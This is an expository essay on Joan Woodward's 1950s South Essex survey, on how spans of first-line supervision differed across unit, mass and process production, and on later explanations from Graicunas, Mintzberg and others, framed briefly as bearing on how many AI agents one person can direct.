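# Production technology and the supervisor's span of control: Joan Woodward's studies and their bearing on AI agents

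## Spans of control and Woodward's three kinds of production

In the 1950s the British sociologist Joan Woodward and her team compared about a hundred manufacturing firms in South Essex, just east of London, and recorded how many workers each factory-floor supervisor oversaw. The average was close to fifty in firms that made standard goods in long runs, fewer than twenty-five in firms that built to order, and fewer than fifteen in chemical works and similar plants. These differences raise the question of whether the number of subordinates one person can direct depends more on the kind of work than on the supervisor's talent. The same question applies to people who direct AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction), since some of the work they delegate is custom and some is routine.

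Woodward (1916–1971) had worked as a manager before she began her research. She took a degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and another in medieval philosophy at Durham, rose during the war to Senior Labour Manager at an ordnance factory in Bridgwater, and joined the University of Liverpool in 1948. In 1953 she moved to the South East Essex Technical College to direct its new Human Relations Research Unit. The college was unfashionable, as Sewell and Phillips (2010) point out in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume of essays in her honour. But it was near a useful variety of industry. The Ford assembly plant at Dagenham dominated the district, and many kinds of small and medium-sized workshops operated around it.

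Part of the unit's money came from the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for rebuilding Europe. According to Lisl Klein's *Working with Joan Woodward* (2010), the scheme that passed such money on to industrial research required the problems to have some bearing on productivity and the research to produce practical results. That may be why the team recorded each firm's commercial success as well as its structure. Woodward published the first results in a pamphlet, *Management and Technology* (1958), and a full account in *Industrial Organization: Theory and Practice* (1965). By then she had moved to Oxford and on to Imperial College London, where she became professor of industrial sociology in 1969. Garrity (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Joan Woodward*, credits her with founding contingency theory, the view that the best way to organize depends on circumstances such as technology,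 size and environment. Garrity also notes that critics called her work oversimplified and limited in scope.

### Observed spans and workable spans

A supervisor's span of control is the number of subordinates who report directly to that supervisor. The span is wide if there are many and narrow if there are few. A first-line supervisor, usually a foreman in a 1950s factory, is at the lowest level of management and directly supervises the people who do the operating work. A foreman's span is therefore made up of workers, while a chief executive's is made up of other managers, and one can widen while the other stays the same or narrows.

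*Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) uses a worked example to show how the span of control affects cost. An organization with 600 people at the production level needs 202 supervisory staff in five layers if every superior has four subordinates. If every superior has five, it needs 150 in four layers.

The average span of control depends on whom researchers count as subordinates. They must decide whether to include an assistant to the supervisor, or a worker whose output the supervisor checks but who reports to someone else. A narrow span does not necessarily mean close control, because a supervisor with few subordinates may spend most of the day on other duties.

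"Span of control" can mean the number of subordinates a supervisor has, or the largest number the supervisor could have and still do the job properly. Woodward measured only the first. Six people can operate a giant oil refinery. Their supervisor has a span of six because the plant needs no more operators, and we can't tell from that figure whether the same supervisor could have handled thirty. A wide span is more informative. If a firm runs with ninety workers to a foreman, as a few of Woodward's did, then ninety is possible in at least some sense, though the count alone doesn't show how good the supervision was.

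We can't safely assume that each firm had tried various spans and settled on the best. According to UNC's *SOCI110 Module 6*, a set of course notes that draws on Woodward's interviews, managers typically did not know why their firm had the span it had, or even that it was unusual. This makes it harder to treat her averages as optimal. It also makes it unlikely that managers were simply following a theory about technology and spans. Her averages are only indirect evidence of how many AI agents a person could direct, because that question is about the largest workable span.

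### The classical limit of five or six

Management writers of the time proposed a maximum workable span. Lyndall Urwick, a British consultant and retired officer, wrote in 1956 that no supervisor could directly supervise more than five, or at the most six, subordinates "whose work interlocks". *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* (Nickols, 2011) attributes this limit to his concerns about morale and communication, since people who answer to an overstretched superior come to feel that those in authority do not know their own minds. Urwick granted that wide spans require fewer managers and encourage initiative at lower levels, but he thought the confusion often outweighed the savings.

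The arithmetic behind the rule came from V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, whose 1933 paper Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration*. Graicunas argued that supervisors underestimate their load because they count only their dealings with each subordinate singly. Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom deals with each of them alone (two relationships). He also deals with Dick in Harry's presence and with Harry in Dick's, which he will find are different matters (two more), and he has to keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick (another two). That makes six. For *n* subordinates there are *n* single relationships, *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships between subordinates and *n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) group relationships, and the total comes to

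*n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n* − 1).

There are 44 relationships among a superior and four subordinates, 100 with five subordinates and 24,708 with twelve. Graicunas concluded that a superior should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four.

Graicunas assumed that limit rather than deriving it from his formula. He supposed that one supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers that four subordinates generate. He also counted every possible relationship, whether or not it took any of the supervisor's time. The limit's only support came from military experience and from an analogy with memory, since most people can repeat back only about six digits after hearing them once.

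Urwick's rule covers only subordinates whose work interlocks, and Graicunas made an exception for routine work. He observed that at the lowest level of an organization each worker often has a set task involving little or no contact with colleagues. In that case the cross and group relationships mostly disappear, leaving only the single ones. For a foreman with 48 subordinates, about Woodward's average for mass production, the full formula gives almost seven quadrillion relationships, but it gives only 48 without the cross and group terms. Such a foreman probably doesn't contradict the rule as Urwick and Graicunas wrote it, only the version people tend to repeat, which leaves out the qualification.

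It is debatable whether mass production fits the exception. Each worker on an assembly line depends on the one before, and in that sense the work interlocks. But the engineers who laid out the line have already dealt with most of that dependence, so little of it should reach the foreman on an ordinary day.

Luther Gulick, who edited the 1937 volume with Urwick, was more careful about numbers. He thought nobody had studied the matter enough to give a final answer. Meier and Bohte report that he expected the right span to depend on how diverse the work was, how stable the organization was and how widely it was spread out. On their reading, when subordinates all do the same task with the same inputs, managers can make their jobs routine, and one person can then supervise more of them. This nearly predicts the wide spans Woodward later found in mass production, but it doesn't obviously explain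 the narrow spans in process plants, where the work is at least as steady.

Herbert Simon criticized the classical principles in 1946 as ambiguous and contradictory. Zoller and Muldoon (2020), in *Journey of a concept*, describe a decline in research on spans of control since the 1970s. They think this is partly because so many factors affect a span that the concept became too imprecise to study well.

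### Unit, mass and process production

Woodward sorted firms by how they made things. Unit production means making single items or small batches to customers' orders. A shipyard, for example, starts building a ship after a customer orders it, and the next ship may be different. Mass production means making large batches or long runs of standard items, as in a car assembly plant. Process production means making liquids, gases or crystalline substances in a continuous or intermittent flow through a plant. The usual example is an oil refinery, where the product isn't divided into separate items until it is put into containers. Woodward divided these groups into finer categories, which she put in the following order.

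| Kind of production | Woodward's categories, in her order | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Units to customers' requirements; prototypes; large equipment built in stages; small batches to customers' orders | Shipyard |
| Mass | Large batches; large batches on assembly lines; mass production in the strict sense | Car assembly plant |
| Process | Chemicals made intermittently in plant that serves several processes; continuous flow of liquids, gases and crystalline substances | Oil refinery |

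The boundary between unit and mass production separates small batches from large ones. Batch size is a matter of degree, so a firm near the boundary could have been classified as either.

She treated the list as a scale of technical complexity, rising from top to bottom. One justification was that making things singly is the oldest form of manufacture and continuous flow the newest. Another was how far the equipment regulates the work. A fitter with hand tools chooses the pace and the method, an operator on a mechanized line chooses very little, and an automated plant runs largely automatically while a few people watch the instruments. UNC's notes define technical complexity as the extent of mechanization. A firm's place on the scale did not track its size. Woodward found unit producers with many employees and process firms with few, which makes it harder to dismiss the differences in span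 as effects of firm size.

Later scholars accepted the order more readily than the name. R. G. Hunt objected in 1970 that unit production can be as complex as process production, and comparing building a prototype with watching a control panel makes his point easy to see. The problem is partly that "complex" can describe the plant or the job. A refinery, for example, is very hard to design but may be fairly simple to operate.

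In 1968 Edward Harvey agreed that complexity was the wrong word and proposed that the scale tracks product change, from the wide range of products in unit production to the nearly fixed output of a process plant. He counted the product changes a firm had made in ten years and the different products it had offered in that time. But how often a firm changes its products is a fact about what it makes, and two firms could change their products equally often while using quite different machinery. It is also unclear what number to enter for a unit producer, whose product changes with practically every order.

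William Starbuck suggested in 1965 that the scale measures smoothness of production. Work in a jobbing workshop arrives irregularly, an assembly line delivers separate items at regular intervals, and a refinery runs continuously. Most later reviewers have preferred this reading. In 1970 Woodward and a colleague, Reeves, reconsidered the scale and described it as one of increasingly impersonal control. In unit production, managers control the work in person. In mass production, they control it through systems of planning and rules. In process production, the machines do most of the controlling.

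The disagreement affects how far the finding applies to other kinds of work. On Harvey's reading, the question is how often the product changes, which is close to asking whether an AI agent's task is bespoke or routine. On Starbuck's, it is how evenly the work flows, and a stream of bespoke tasks could in principle flow quite evenly. None of these readings easily explains why first-line spans widen from unit to mass production and then narrow from mass to process production. A quantity that only rises or only falls along the scale cannot produce that pattern if spans simply widen as it increases, so some other factor must change direction in the middle.

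Woodward found that mass production firms tended to be bureaucratic, while unit and process firms, at the two ends of her scale, tended to be organic. A bureaucratic organization, in this neutral, technical sense, settles in advance who does what and how, through fixed duties, written rules and a clear chain of authority. It relies on standardization, coordinating work by fixing its methods, outputs or required skills beforehand. An organic organization, a type that Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker described in their research on firms facing change, does little of this. People's tasks shift as needs arise, and they coordinate mainly by mutual adjustment, which means informal communication among those who do the work.

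These are two ends of a range, and a firm can fall anywhere along it. Woodward counted about twice as many organic firms as bureaucratic ones in South Essex. Some of the organic firms had chosen to work that way, while others had stayed organic even though their managers had tried to introduce formal arrangements.

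## The South Essex survey and its figures

Woodward's original aim, according to her 1958 pamphlet, was to find out whether applying the principles of organization that management writers recommended went together with business success. Technology entered the study later. According to van Niekerk's *Organization Theory* (1979), the team first studied only the relations between line managers, who give orders to the people doing the work, and staff specialists, who advise them. The team couldn't make sense of those relations in isolation, so they widened the study to the whole structure of management and supervision. The figures on first-line supervisors come from this wider study.

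### Choosing and visiting the firms

The survey ran from 1953 to 1957, though Sewell and Phillips put the end of the main study in 1958. It covered 91 percent of the firms in the area with more than a hundred employees, according to van Niekerk. The *Contingency Theory* episode page of the podcast Talking About Organizations gives the number of firms surveyed only as over one hundred. If it was close to a hundred, the district had about 110 firms of that size, and the team missed about ten.

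The management scholar Henry Mintzberg's *The Structuring of Organizations* instead describes the sample as about half of all the manufacturing firms in the region. The two fractions agree if the firms the team left out were mostly small. Together they suggest that the district had about two hundred manufacturers, roughly ninety of them with a hundred employees or fewer.

The survey was close to a census of the larger firms, so there is little reason to worry that the researchers picked firms that suited them. A jobbing shop where the owner supervises everyone personally would have been too small to qualify, so the figures for unit production describe custom work in firms big enough to have foremen. Some firms had over a thousand employees. Electronics, chemicals and engineering were prominent among the industries.

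Visits lasted from half a day to a week. The researchers recorded spans of control at several levels, the firm's reliance on formal rules, the size of its administrative staff relative to the rest, its manufacturing methods and some of its background. The reference entry *Woodward, Joan* also mentions the amount of written communication and how clearly each firm defined people's duties. Half a day is long enough to count foremen and the workers under them, if the firm keeps decent records, but not to learn much about how people got on with each other. Woodward did report on attitudes and the tone of industrial relations, and van Niekerk mentions Rose's 1975 objection that her data on behavior and attitudes were not very useful for comparing technologies. The spans of control are probably among the more reliable data she collected, since they depend mainly on counting.

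The team kept its visits short so that it could cover a large number of firms. Most earlier research on organizations had been separate case studies, and a researcher who studies one factory cannot tell whether a wide span of control goes with the technology or is peculiar to that factory. The team returned to some firms for more intensive study.

The researchers graded a firm's commercial success by its profitability, market share, reputation and quality of management. Profitability and market share are at least partly matters of record, but reputation depends on whom one asks, and quality of management is close to what the study was supposed to explain. A researcher who thinks a firm is sensibly organized will probably also think it well managed, so the firm will count as successful partly because of how it is organized. Van Niekerk gives no weights for these criteria, so it is hard to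 say how much this matters.

### Turning to technology

The first results showed that firms differed a great deal in their organization, but these differences were not related to size, industry or success. About half of the firms had adopted some of the standard principles, such as definite lines of authority, but they were not reliably more successful than the others.

Woodward and her colleagues then grouped the firms by how they made things. They reasoned that a firm's objectives, meaning what it makes and for which market, restrict the techniques it can use. For instance, a company can't build a new prototype of electronic equipment with the methods of mass production. This makes it unlikely that the results arose because firms chose a technology to suit the structure they already had.

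In the pamphlet, technical complexity meant how far people can control a production process and predict its results. A chemical plant ranks high because its managers know more about what limits output, and can set targets and meet them more easily, than managers in even the most modern mass-production engineering shop. Technical complexity in this sense differs somewhat from the extent of mechanization, though the two usually go together in a factory. In principle, it could be used to rank work that involves hardly any machinery.

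The team turned to technology after other explanations had failed, so the survey did not test a prediction about it. Researchers who try many ways of grouping a hundred firms have a fair chance of finding some pattern by luck. A stronger pattern is less likely to be luck, and the pattern for first-line spans is very strong.

### The first-line spans

On average, a first-line supervisor had about 23 subordinates in unit production, 48 in mass production and 13 in process production. Mintzberg reproduces Woodward's chart of how the firms were spread around these averages, which groups them in steps of ten, from fewer than ten workers per supervisor to between 81 and 90. Virtually none of the unit or process firms reached even the average for mass production, so a few extreme cases can't have produced the difference. The mass producers varied widely, though. Some had spans above eighty, and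 if 48 is a mean, others must have been well below it.

Each firm's entry in the chart is the average span of control among its supervisors. A factory with five foremen therefore counts as much as one with fifty, and the chart doesn't show how much spans varied within a factory. A mass producer with an average of 48 might have had one foreman with 20 workers in the toolroom and another with 75 on the line.

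The chart covers 78 firms (23 unit, 30 mass and 25 process), about twenty fewer than the survey as a whole. Most of the missing firms probably didn't belong to a single group. Mintzberg writes that Woodward placed each firm's production in one or more categories, and a chemical works that also packs its product in large batches would fall into two. He counts eleven categories but lists only nine, all of them pure types, and the other two may well have been for mixtures. (Van Niekerk counts ten.)

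Woodward's count of management committees covered 80 firms, made up of 24 unit producers, 31 mass producers and 25 process firms. The chart of spans is therefore missing one unit producer and one mass producer. Mintzberg doesn't explain why, but perhaps the team never got usable figures for them. Omitting two of the 80 firms could hardly change the result.

It is less clear whether 23, 48 and 13 are means or medians. Mintzberg calls them averages, which could be either. He uses "median" for the figures that cover all firms, so the group figures may be means. But van Niekerk reports that Woodward used group medians when she compared successful firms with the rest.

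We can check whether the published figures fit together. If the three averages are means, the 78 firms taken together have a mean of

(23 × 23 + 30 × 48 + 25 × 13) / 78 ≈ 29.

Yet the median for all firms, according to Mintzberg, was in the high thirties. This is odd because the mean is lower, and a few very wide spans normally pull the mean above the median. It is also odd given how few of the firms were mass producers. For the median of 78 firms to be 37 or more, at least 39 of them need a span that wide. Only 30 were mass producers, so even if all of them had such a span, at least nine unit or process firms would need one too.

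The figures could be reconciled if the median also includes the twenty or so firms that fitted no single group, and most of those had wide spans. Otherwise one of the figures is probably slightly wrong. I would not rely on the difference between 23 and, say, 26, but the gap between mass production and the other two groups is far too large for this kind of error to remove.

### Spans and ratios in the rest of the hierarchy

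At Woodward's averages, a factory with 480 operators would need about 21 first-line supervisors for unit production, 10 for mass production and 37 for process production. The table lists these numbers beside her figures for the higher levels of management.

| | Unit | Mass | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers per first-line supervisor | 23 | 48 | 13 |
| First-line supervisors for 480 operators | 21 | 10 | 37 |
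| Middle managers' spans | Widest | Narrower | Narrowest |
| Chief executive's immediate subordinates | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Non-managers per manager | 23 | 16 | 8 |

Only the first-line supervisor's span rises and then falls along the scale from unit to process production. The chief executive's span widens throughout, while the middle managers' spans narrow. Technology therefore has no single effect on "the span of control". A move from unit to mass production goes with wider spans at the bottom and the top and narrower ones between. Someone with data only on chief executives would conclude that process production has the widest spans.

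The figures for chief executives bear most directly on the classical limit of five or six immediate subordinates. The median across all firms was six, within the limit Urwick favored. But the number ranged from two to eighteen, and in five firms that Woodward counted as successful the chief executive had more than twelve. Chief executives of mass producers came closest to the limit, often having between five and seven. The rule described the typical chief executive quite well, but firms could succeed without following it.

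However, a chief executive with ten subordinates in a process firm may not have directed all ten alone. Mintzberg quotes Woodward's count of firms with a management committee or executive board. Twenty of the 25 process firms had one, compared with ten of the 31 mass producers and three of the 24 unit producers. If a committee makes many of the decisions, the number of people who report to its most senior member is weak evidence of how many one person can manage.

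Mass-production firms have more managers than their wide first-line spans suggest. For 480 non-managers, Woodward's ratios of managers to other staff imply about 21 managers in unit production, 30 in mass production and 60 in process production. The mass producer has more managers than the unit producer, although it needs only half as many first-line supervisors. With 48 workers to a foreman, it has ten foremen, so on these numbers about twenty of its thirty managers work above the foremen or beside them.

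This arithmetic is rough, and for unit production it gives an impossible result. The ratio implies 21 managers, but the span requires 21 first-line supervisors, which leaves no chief executive. The two measures can't have covered exactly the same people. Van Niekerk describes the ratio as managers and supervisors to total personnel, and if that total includes clerks and maintenance workers, the factory has room for a few more managers. Averages taken over many firms also need not be consistent when applied to a single imaginary firm.

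The published ratios of clerical and administrative staff to production workers have a worse problem. Mintzberg gives them as one to one in unit production, four to one in mass production and nine to one in process production. Taken literally, these ratios mean that a mass producer with 480 operators would employ 1,920 clerks and administrators, and a unit producer would employ one clerk or administrator for every craftsman. The unit production ratio contradicts Mintzberg's own account, in which unit producers have very little administration.

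The numbers make sense if they were inverted at some point. There would then be nine production workers to each clerical or administrative employee in unit production, four in mass production and one in process production. This fits the finding, which van Niekerk also reports, that the share of such staff rose along the scale. The factory with 480 operators would have about 53 such staff in unit production, 120 in mass production and 480 in process production. I think this reading is very likely right, but it is a reconstruction. Van Niekerk lists indirect labor (such as maintenance) separately from clerical staff, and the ratios may apply to either group or to both.

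Moving from unit to process production, the number of levels of management rose steadily, labor costs fell, and more of the production supervisors were graduates. The proportion of skilled workers, however, was lowest in mass production, where the first-line span was widest. That makes skill an obvious candidate for explaining why the spans differ.

### Successful firms and typical firms

Once Woodward sorted the firms by technology, she also found a pattern among the successful ones in each group: "Many of their organizational characteristics approximated to the median of their production group." In unit production, for example, the median firm had three levels of authority. A successful unit producer would probably have three as well, and one with two or four was more likely to be among the less successful.

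An invented example may help to explain why the team could miss this before they sorted the firms. Suppose the best unit, mass and process producers have first-line spans close to 23, 48 and 13 respectively, and weaker firms in each group have wider or narrower spans. A span of 30 is rather wide for a unit producer and very narrow for a mass producer. If we pool all the firms, both successful and unsuccessful ones have narrow, middling and wide spans, so no single span goes with success even though span matters within every group.

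Similarly, the classical principles did not predict success across all the firms, but successful mass producers did tend to apply them. Van Niekerk suggests that this was because many early writers on management had gained their business experience in large-batch and mass production. On this account, they described those firms correctly but wrongly assumed that the same principles applied to all firms.

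This second finding goes further than the first, on weaker evidence. The researchers counted the spans, but they graded success partly by their own opinion. If they tended to give higher grades to firms that looked normal for their line of business, they would have found that successful firms were typical even if being typical had not helped those firms. The finding also covers only "many" characteristics, so the successful firms may not have been especially close to the median on others.

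Even if the association was real, it could have arisen in more than one way. A structure that suits the technology may help a firm to succeed. But a failing firm may also move away from the median because it lays off workers or loses foremen. Managers may also copy successful competitors, in which case the typical structure is just the popular one. Copying seems less likely for first-line spans, because managers often did not know that theirs was unusual.

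Woodward measured the spans that firms had, not the spans they could have managed, so the finding doesn't show that 48 is the best span for mass production either. Several later researchers tested whether firms typical for their technology do better.

### One district in the 1950s

Some of the survey's limits come from its location, because the average for each type of production depends on which firms the district had. The chemical industry was prominent in South Essex, and highly automated plants need few operators. Mintzberg points out that steel companies also use process production but employ many operators, and he thinks their structures look more like those of mass producers. If Woodward had surveyed a steel town, her process group might have had a much wider average span, and the fall from 48 to 13 might have been smaller or absent. A different mix of prototypes, large equipment and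 small batches could also have changed the unit production average, even if each type of firm had stayed the same.

The survey also recorded each firm roughly once. It compared mass producers with unit producers, but did not follow firms as they changed technology to see whether their spans changed too. Some other lasting difference between the kinds of firm could therefore explain the difference in spans found in the survey. According to Talking About Organizations, follow-up studies did look at firms in transition and largely confirmed the earlier results.

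Supervisors and managers in unit production were on average about ten years older than those elsewhere, and had learned their trade through long practical experience. Process firms had better-qualified managers, gave them more training and promoted more of them from within. The three groups therefore differed in their supervisors as well as their technology. A supervisor who knows the craft well may spend much of the day on technical problems, and would then have fewer subordinates than a foreman whose whole job is to keep a line staffed.

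A researcher today would try to separate these influences statistically, by comparing firms that differ in technology but are similar in size and in the skill of their workers. Woodward compared group averages instead, and with 78 firms she could not have separated the influences very far anyway. Dividing each of the three groups into small, medium and large firms would have left an average of fewer than nine firms per subgroup, and dividing them again by skill would have left some subgroups with one or two.

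Size could still be a hidden cause, even though firm size was not linked to technology. Firm size could affect spans within each group, and the number of people in a department may matter more to a foreman than the number in the firm. Later statistical studies examined size as a rival explanation. Van Niekerk also notes that Woodward found several types of structure in each category of technology, so even in her own data a firm's technology did not determine its organization.

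## Case studies and the explanation of the spans

A count of foremen and workers can show that spans differ with the kind of production, but not why. Woodward's team followed the survey with closer studies of fewer firms, and in her 1965 book she argued in detail that each kind of firm got its structure from the way it made things. Van Niekerk is therefore a little harsh in criticizing her for linking technology to structure without explaining the link in causal terms.

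### How work reached the shop floor

Woodward described how work passed between departments in each kind of firm. A unit producer sold a product first, then designed it, then made it. Its salespeople needed technical knowledge because every order was different and they had to settle the details with the designers. The designers also worked closely with production.

A mass producer designed a product well in advance, made it, and sold it from stock. In two firms of this kind, middle managers in sales did not know the names of managers at their own level in production and research, although they all ate in the same canteen. Woodward thought mass producers worked better when these departments were physically apart.

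Process firms developed their product and plant and secured a market before they began production, because a plant that runs continuously needs buyers for its output. These firms planned far ahead, and one expected to take twenty years to recover the cost of a butane plant.

The order of these steps affects how many problems reach a first-line supervisor. In unit production, the shop floor may have to deal with a customer's change of mind in the middle of a job. In mass production, the stock of finished goods absorbs many changes in demand, and the designers have usually finished before the foreman starts. In process production, most of the hard decisions come before the plant opens.

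### Unit production

A unit producer's product changes with each order, so specialists can't work out one best method for everyone to follow. Expensive special-purpose machines make little sense either, because they may be useless for the next order. Starbuck and Dutton explained in 1973 that such plants therefore rely on simple, versatile machines and on skilled operators who understand what each product requires.

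These operators settle much of the coordination by mutual adjustment. They take the problems they can't settle to the first-line supervisor, who is directly responsible for production and has hardly any planning staff to pass them on to. For instance, if a part doesn't fit a prototype, the cause may be a bad drawing or bad machining. Someone has to find out which, and the answer may be of little use on the next order. A supervisor who spends the day on such problems can't have very many subordinates.

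Skilled workers need less watching, so a foreman should be able to supervise more of them than assembly-line workers, but the foremen of skilled workers had half as many. The explanation works only if non-standard problems take more of the supervisor's time than the workers' skill saves. That is plausible, but we can't tell from Woodward's counts how large either effect was.

### Mass production

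When a firm makes the same item thousands of times, the job is worth studying in detail beforehand because any saving recurs with every item. Specialists choose the method, sequence and pace, and planners decide what to make and when. According to van Niekerk, Woodward found work study and production scheduling most developed in large-batch and mass production. The people who administered production there were also the furthest removed from those who supervised the shop floor. The foreman therefore doesn't make the decisions that fill the day of a supervisor in unit production. The remaining duties, such as finding a replacement for an absent worker, take less time per subordinate, so one foreman can supervise more people.

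Other people now do some of the work the foreman used to do. Mintzberg points out that middle managers in mass production had to spend much of their time dealing with staff specialists, and he thinks this is why their spans were fairly narrow while the foremen's were wide.

Mass production also creates a need for supervision. Woodward found that pressure on people was most severe there and conflict most likely, and Mintzberg describes managers who believed that bored workers had to be watched and pushed constantly. If this need were the main influence on spans, foremen in mass production would have had the fewest subordinates, but they had the most. The time saved by fixed methods must have outweighed the need for closer supervision, at least in the typical firm.

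First-level supervisors in mass production did not always have wide spans of control. McLennan's *Electronics Limited 1* describes a mass-production electronics firm in the north-west of England that made three complex products. Researchers from the London School of Economics studied two of its departments, where 370 men worked in three rotating shifts. The supervisors they studied included 24 at the first level, or one for about every 15 workers. That is less than a third of Woodward's average span for mass production, and it is also below her average for unit production.

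The complexity of the products may partly explain the narrow spans. The firm may also have given the title of supervisor to people whom Woodward would have counted as senior workers, since each department had two or three levels of supervision. One firm can't disprove an average across thirty firms, but it shows that long runs don't guarantee wide spans.

The same school had been studying supervisors' jobs in a number of plants since 1959. According to *A Note on the Role of Production Foremen in One Case Study* (1964), the first part of that research led to the view that supervisory systems have no simple relationship with technology, because organizational and human factors can also strongly shape the job.

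### Process production

In an automated process plant, the equipment does work that people in a mass-production firm do by following rules. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the typewriter to explain this in 1972. Offices once had rules about the size and clarity of handwriting, and the typewriter made those rules unnecessary because it can form letters in only one way. A refinery's pipes and control devices similarly fix the route and treatment of the oil, so the firm doesn't need a large unskilled workforce to follow instructions.

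The people who remain watch the instruments or keep the plant in repair. Maintenance is skilled work, and faults are unpredictable. Woodward herself attributed the narrow spans of unit and process firms to their small work groups, whose members had closer and more informal relations with their supervisors.

However, a process supervisor could have few subordinates for reasons unrelated to how much attention they need. A plant that runs day and night needs someone in charge of every shift, even one of six people. Process firms can also afford more supervisors. Woodward mentioned their "reduced need for labour economy" as one reason for their good industrial relations, and it could equally explain their narrow spans. Where labor is a small part of total cost and a mistake can stop the whole plant, an extra foreman costs little compared with the stoppage that closer supervision might prevent.

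The good relations may not come from the technology. Dawson (1992), in *Technology*, describes Duncan Gallie's 1978 study of four BP oil refineries, one technologically advanced and one less advanced in each of France and England. Gallie concluded that advanced automation was compatible with very different degrees of harmony between workers and managers, and that the wider society mattered far more. The refinery workers' grievances were mostly about shift work and staffing levels rather than boredom. His findings count against the idea that process technology reliably produces friendly work groups, but not against the finding that it goes with narrow spans of control.

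R. G. Hunt, who had objected to the name "technical complexity", offered a simpler account of why unit and process firms resemble each other, based on exceptions. For a supervisor, these are the cases that a worker can't settle alone and that take up the supervisor's time. In Hunt's view, unit producers handle only exceptions because no order is standard, and people in process firms do so because the plant handles everything else. Mass producers meet fewer and less critical exceptions, and can handle many of them by formal routine. He called mass producers "performance" organizations and the other two kinds "problem-solving" organizations.

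Exceptions make up most of the human work in unit production, much less of it in mass production, and most of it again in process production, so their share changes direction in the middle of Woodward's scale, as the first-line spans do. But a large share can mean many exceptions or few. A unit supervisor may handle them all day, while a process supervisor may go several shifts before one occurs, though it matters a great deal when it does. The unit supervisor has no time for more subordinates, whereas the firm keeps the process supervisor's crew small even though he or she may have plenty of time on most days.

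### Standardization, mutual adjustment and the size of work units

Mintzberg generalized these explanations into two hypotheses about how many people an organization places under one manager. He called this number "unit size" rather than "span of control" because direct supervision is only one way of coordinating a group.

Mintzberg hypothesized that the more an organization relies on standardization, the larger its work units will be. He included the standardization of results and skills as well as work methods. The Bank of America once had over 600 branches reporting directly to its headquarters. The bank's officers said they wanted branch managers to be self-reliant, but Mintzberg thought such a span would have been impossible without tight control of results, many rules, and much training. Standardized skills can have the same effect. Mintzberg and fifty fellow professors worked under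 a single dean, with no department heads, because each already knew how to do the job.

William Ouchi and John Dowling tested the skills part of the explanation in retail stores in 1974. They compared four measures of department managers' spans with the size of the store's training staff and its high-price image, which they treated as signs of a professional sales force. All the correlations were positive. But a high-price image is a rather indirect sign of skill, and an expensive store might differ from a cheap one in many other ways.

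Mintzberg's hypothesis about mutual adjustment is that units are smaller when their members have complex, interdependent tasks. This is partly because such people need the manager more often, but they also need to talk to each other informally and face to face, which becomes difficult in a large group. He cites one study in which groups of more than ten tended to split into cliques, and another in which five to seven members was the best size for reaching consensus. Organizations appoint a manager for each group, however small, even if that person is little more than its spokesperson, so the measured span of control is narrow.

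A narrow span can go with loose control, because a group may be kept small so that its members can manage without much supervision. A wide span can also leave people little freedom. The most tightly controlled people in an organization are often unskilled operators in its largest units, whose work leaves them few choices. When Mintzberg spoke to eighty branch managers of Canadian banks about managerial work, the discussion afterwards was mostly about their frustration with head-office rules, which constrained them even if their immediate superiors left them alone.

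The two hypotheses can give opposite predictions for experts, who have standardized skills but also tend to do complex work. Mintzberg argues that the size of their unit depends on whether their tasks are interdependent. Accountants or teachers who each serve their own clients can work in large units, while researchers on a joint project need small ones. Marshall Meyer's study of 254 state and local finance departments fits this explanation, since spans were narrowest where expertise was highest. Meyer attributed the narrow spans to the need for frequent consultation rather than to expertise itself.

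Mintzberg's hypotheses fit Woodward's three groups of firms, but he knew her figures when he wrote them, so the fit doesn't count as a successful prediction. The argument about small groups also can't explain the spans by itself. If a work group does best with fewer than ten members, a unit production foreman with 23 subordinates must have had at least three groups, and something else must determine how many groups one foreman supervises.

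Dawson summarizes Tavistock Institute research in the Durham coal mines that raises a similar difficulty. Miners had traditionally worked in self-regulating groups of six, and their supervisor, the deputy, mostly provided them with services. When the mines introduced conveyor belts, managers divided the tasks among separate workers, and the deputies had to take much more control, which the miners resisted. Output and morale fell.

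The Tavistock researchers then helped set up teams of forty who shared their pay and went on to the next task when they finished their own. The machinery stayed the same, but managers no longer had to provide all the coordination, and output improved. So the need for supervision depended on how managers divided the work as well as on the equipment. Mutual adjustment also worked in a team of forty, although the team contained smaller groups.

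Mintzberg's account also assumes that one means of coordination can replace another, so that a manager who relies on standards can do less direct supervision. Ouchi and Maguire, in *Organizational Control*, studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that personal surveillance and output measurement were independent of each other, not substitutes. Managers measured outputs when they needed to give legitimate evidence of performance, and watched and instructed people when they knew which methods led to which results.

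This counts against the idea that measuring results automatically frees a manager's time, as in Mintzberg's explanation of the Bank of America. It is less of a problem for his explanation of mass production, which depends on fixed methods, but it suggests a complication there, since routine work is also the easiest to supervise closely. A foreman with 48 workers might have known exactly how each should do the job but not had time to check.

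### Control systems

Woodward came to think that technology explained less in the middle of her scale than at the ends. In large-batch and mass production, she wrote in 1965, it "did not so much determine organization as define the limits" within which managers could choose. Her team at Imperial College therefore began a project on management control systems, the ways managers plan, coordinate and monitor work and feed back information on its progress. They hypothesized that in batch production the control system comes between technology and structure, so researchers who knew a firm's control system could predict aspects of its structure that they could not predict from its technology alone.

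In 1970 Reeves and Woodward combined their scale of control, from personal through impersonal to mechanical, with a second scale, from integrated to fragmented. Control is integrated if a single system sets the standards for cost, quality and delivery and resolves conflicts between them. It is fragmented if separate departments set these standards more or less independently. Dawson reports how Woodward's original firms fell into the four combinations.

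| Control system | Where most of the firms were |
|---|---|
| Personal and integrated | 75% of unit and small-batch firms |
| Personal and fragmented | 35% of large-batch and mass producers |
| Impersonal and fragmented | 40% of large-batch and mass producers |
| Impersonal or mechanical, and integrated | 95% of process firms |

Reeves and Woodward thought that firms normally moved down this list as they grew and their technology developed. The table helps explain why unit and process firms had similar structures despite their very different equipment. In both, a person or a control system could settle conflicts between cost, quality and delivery. In mass production, inspectors, accountants and planners could all make separate demands on a foreman.

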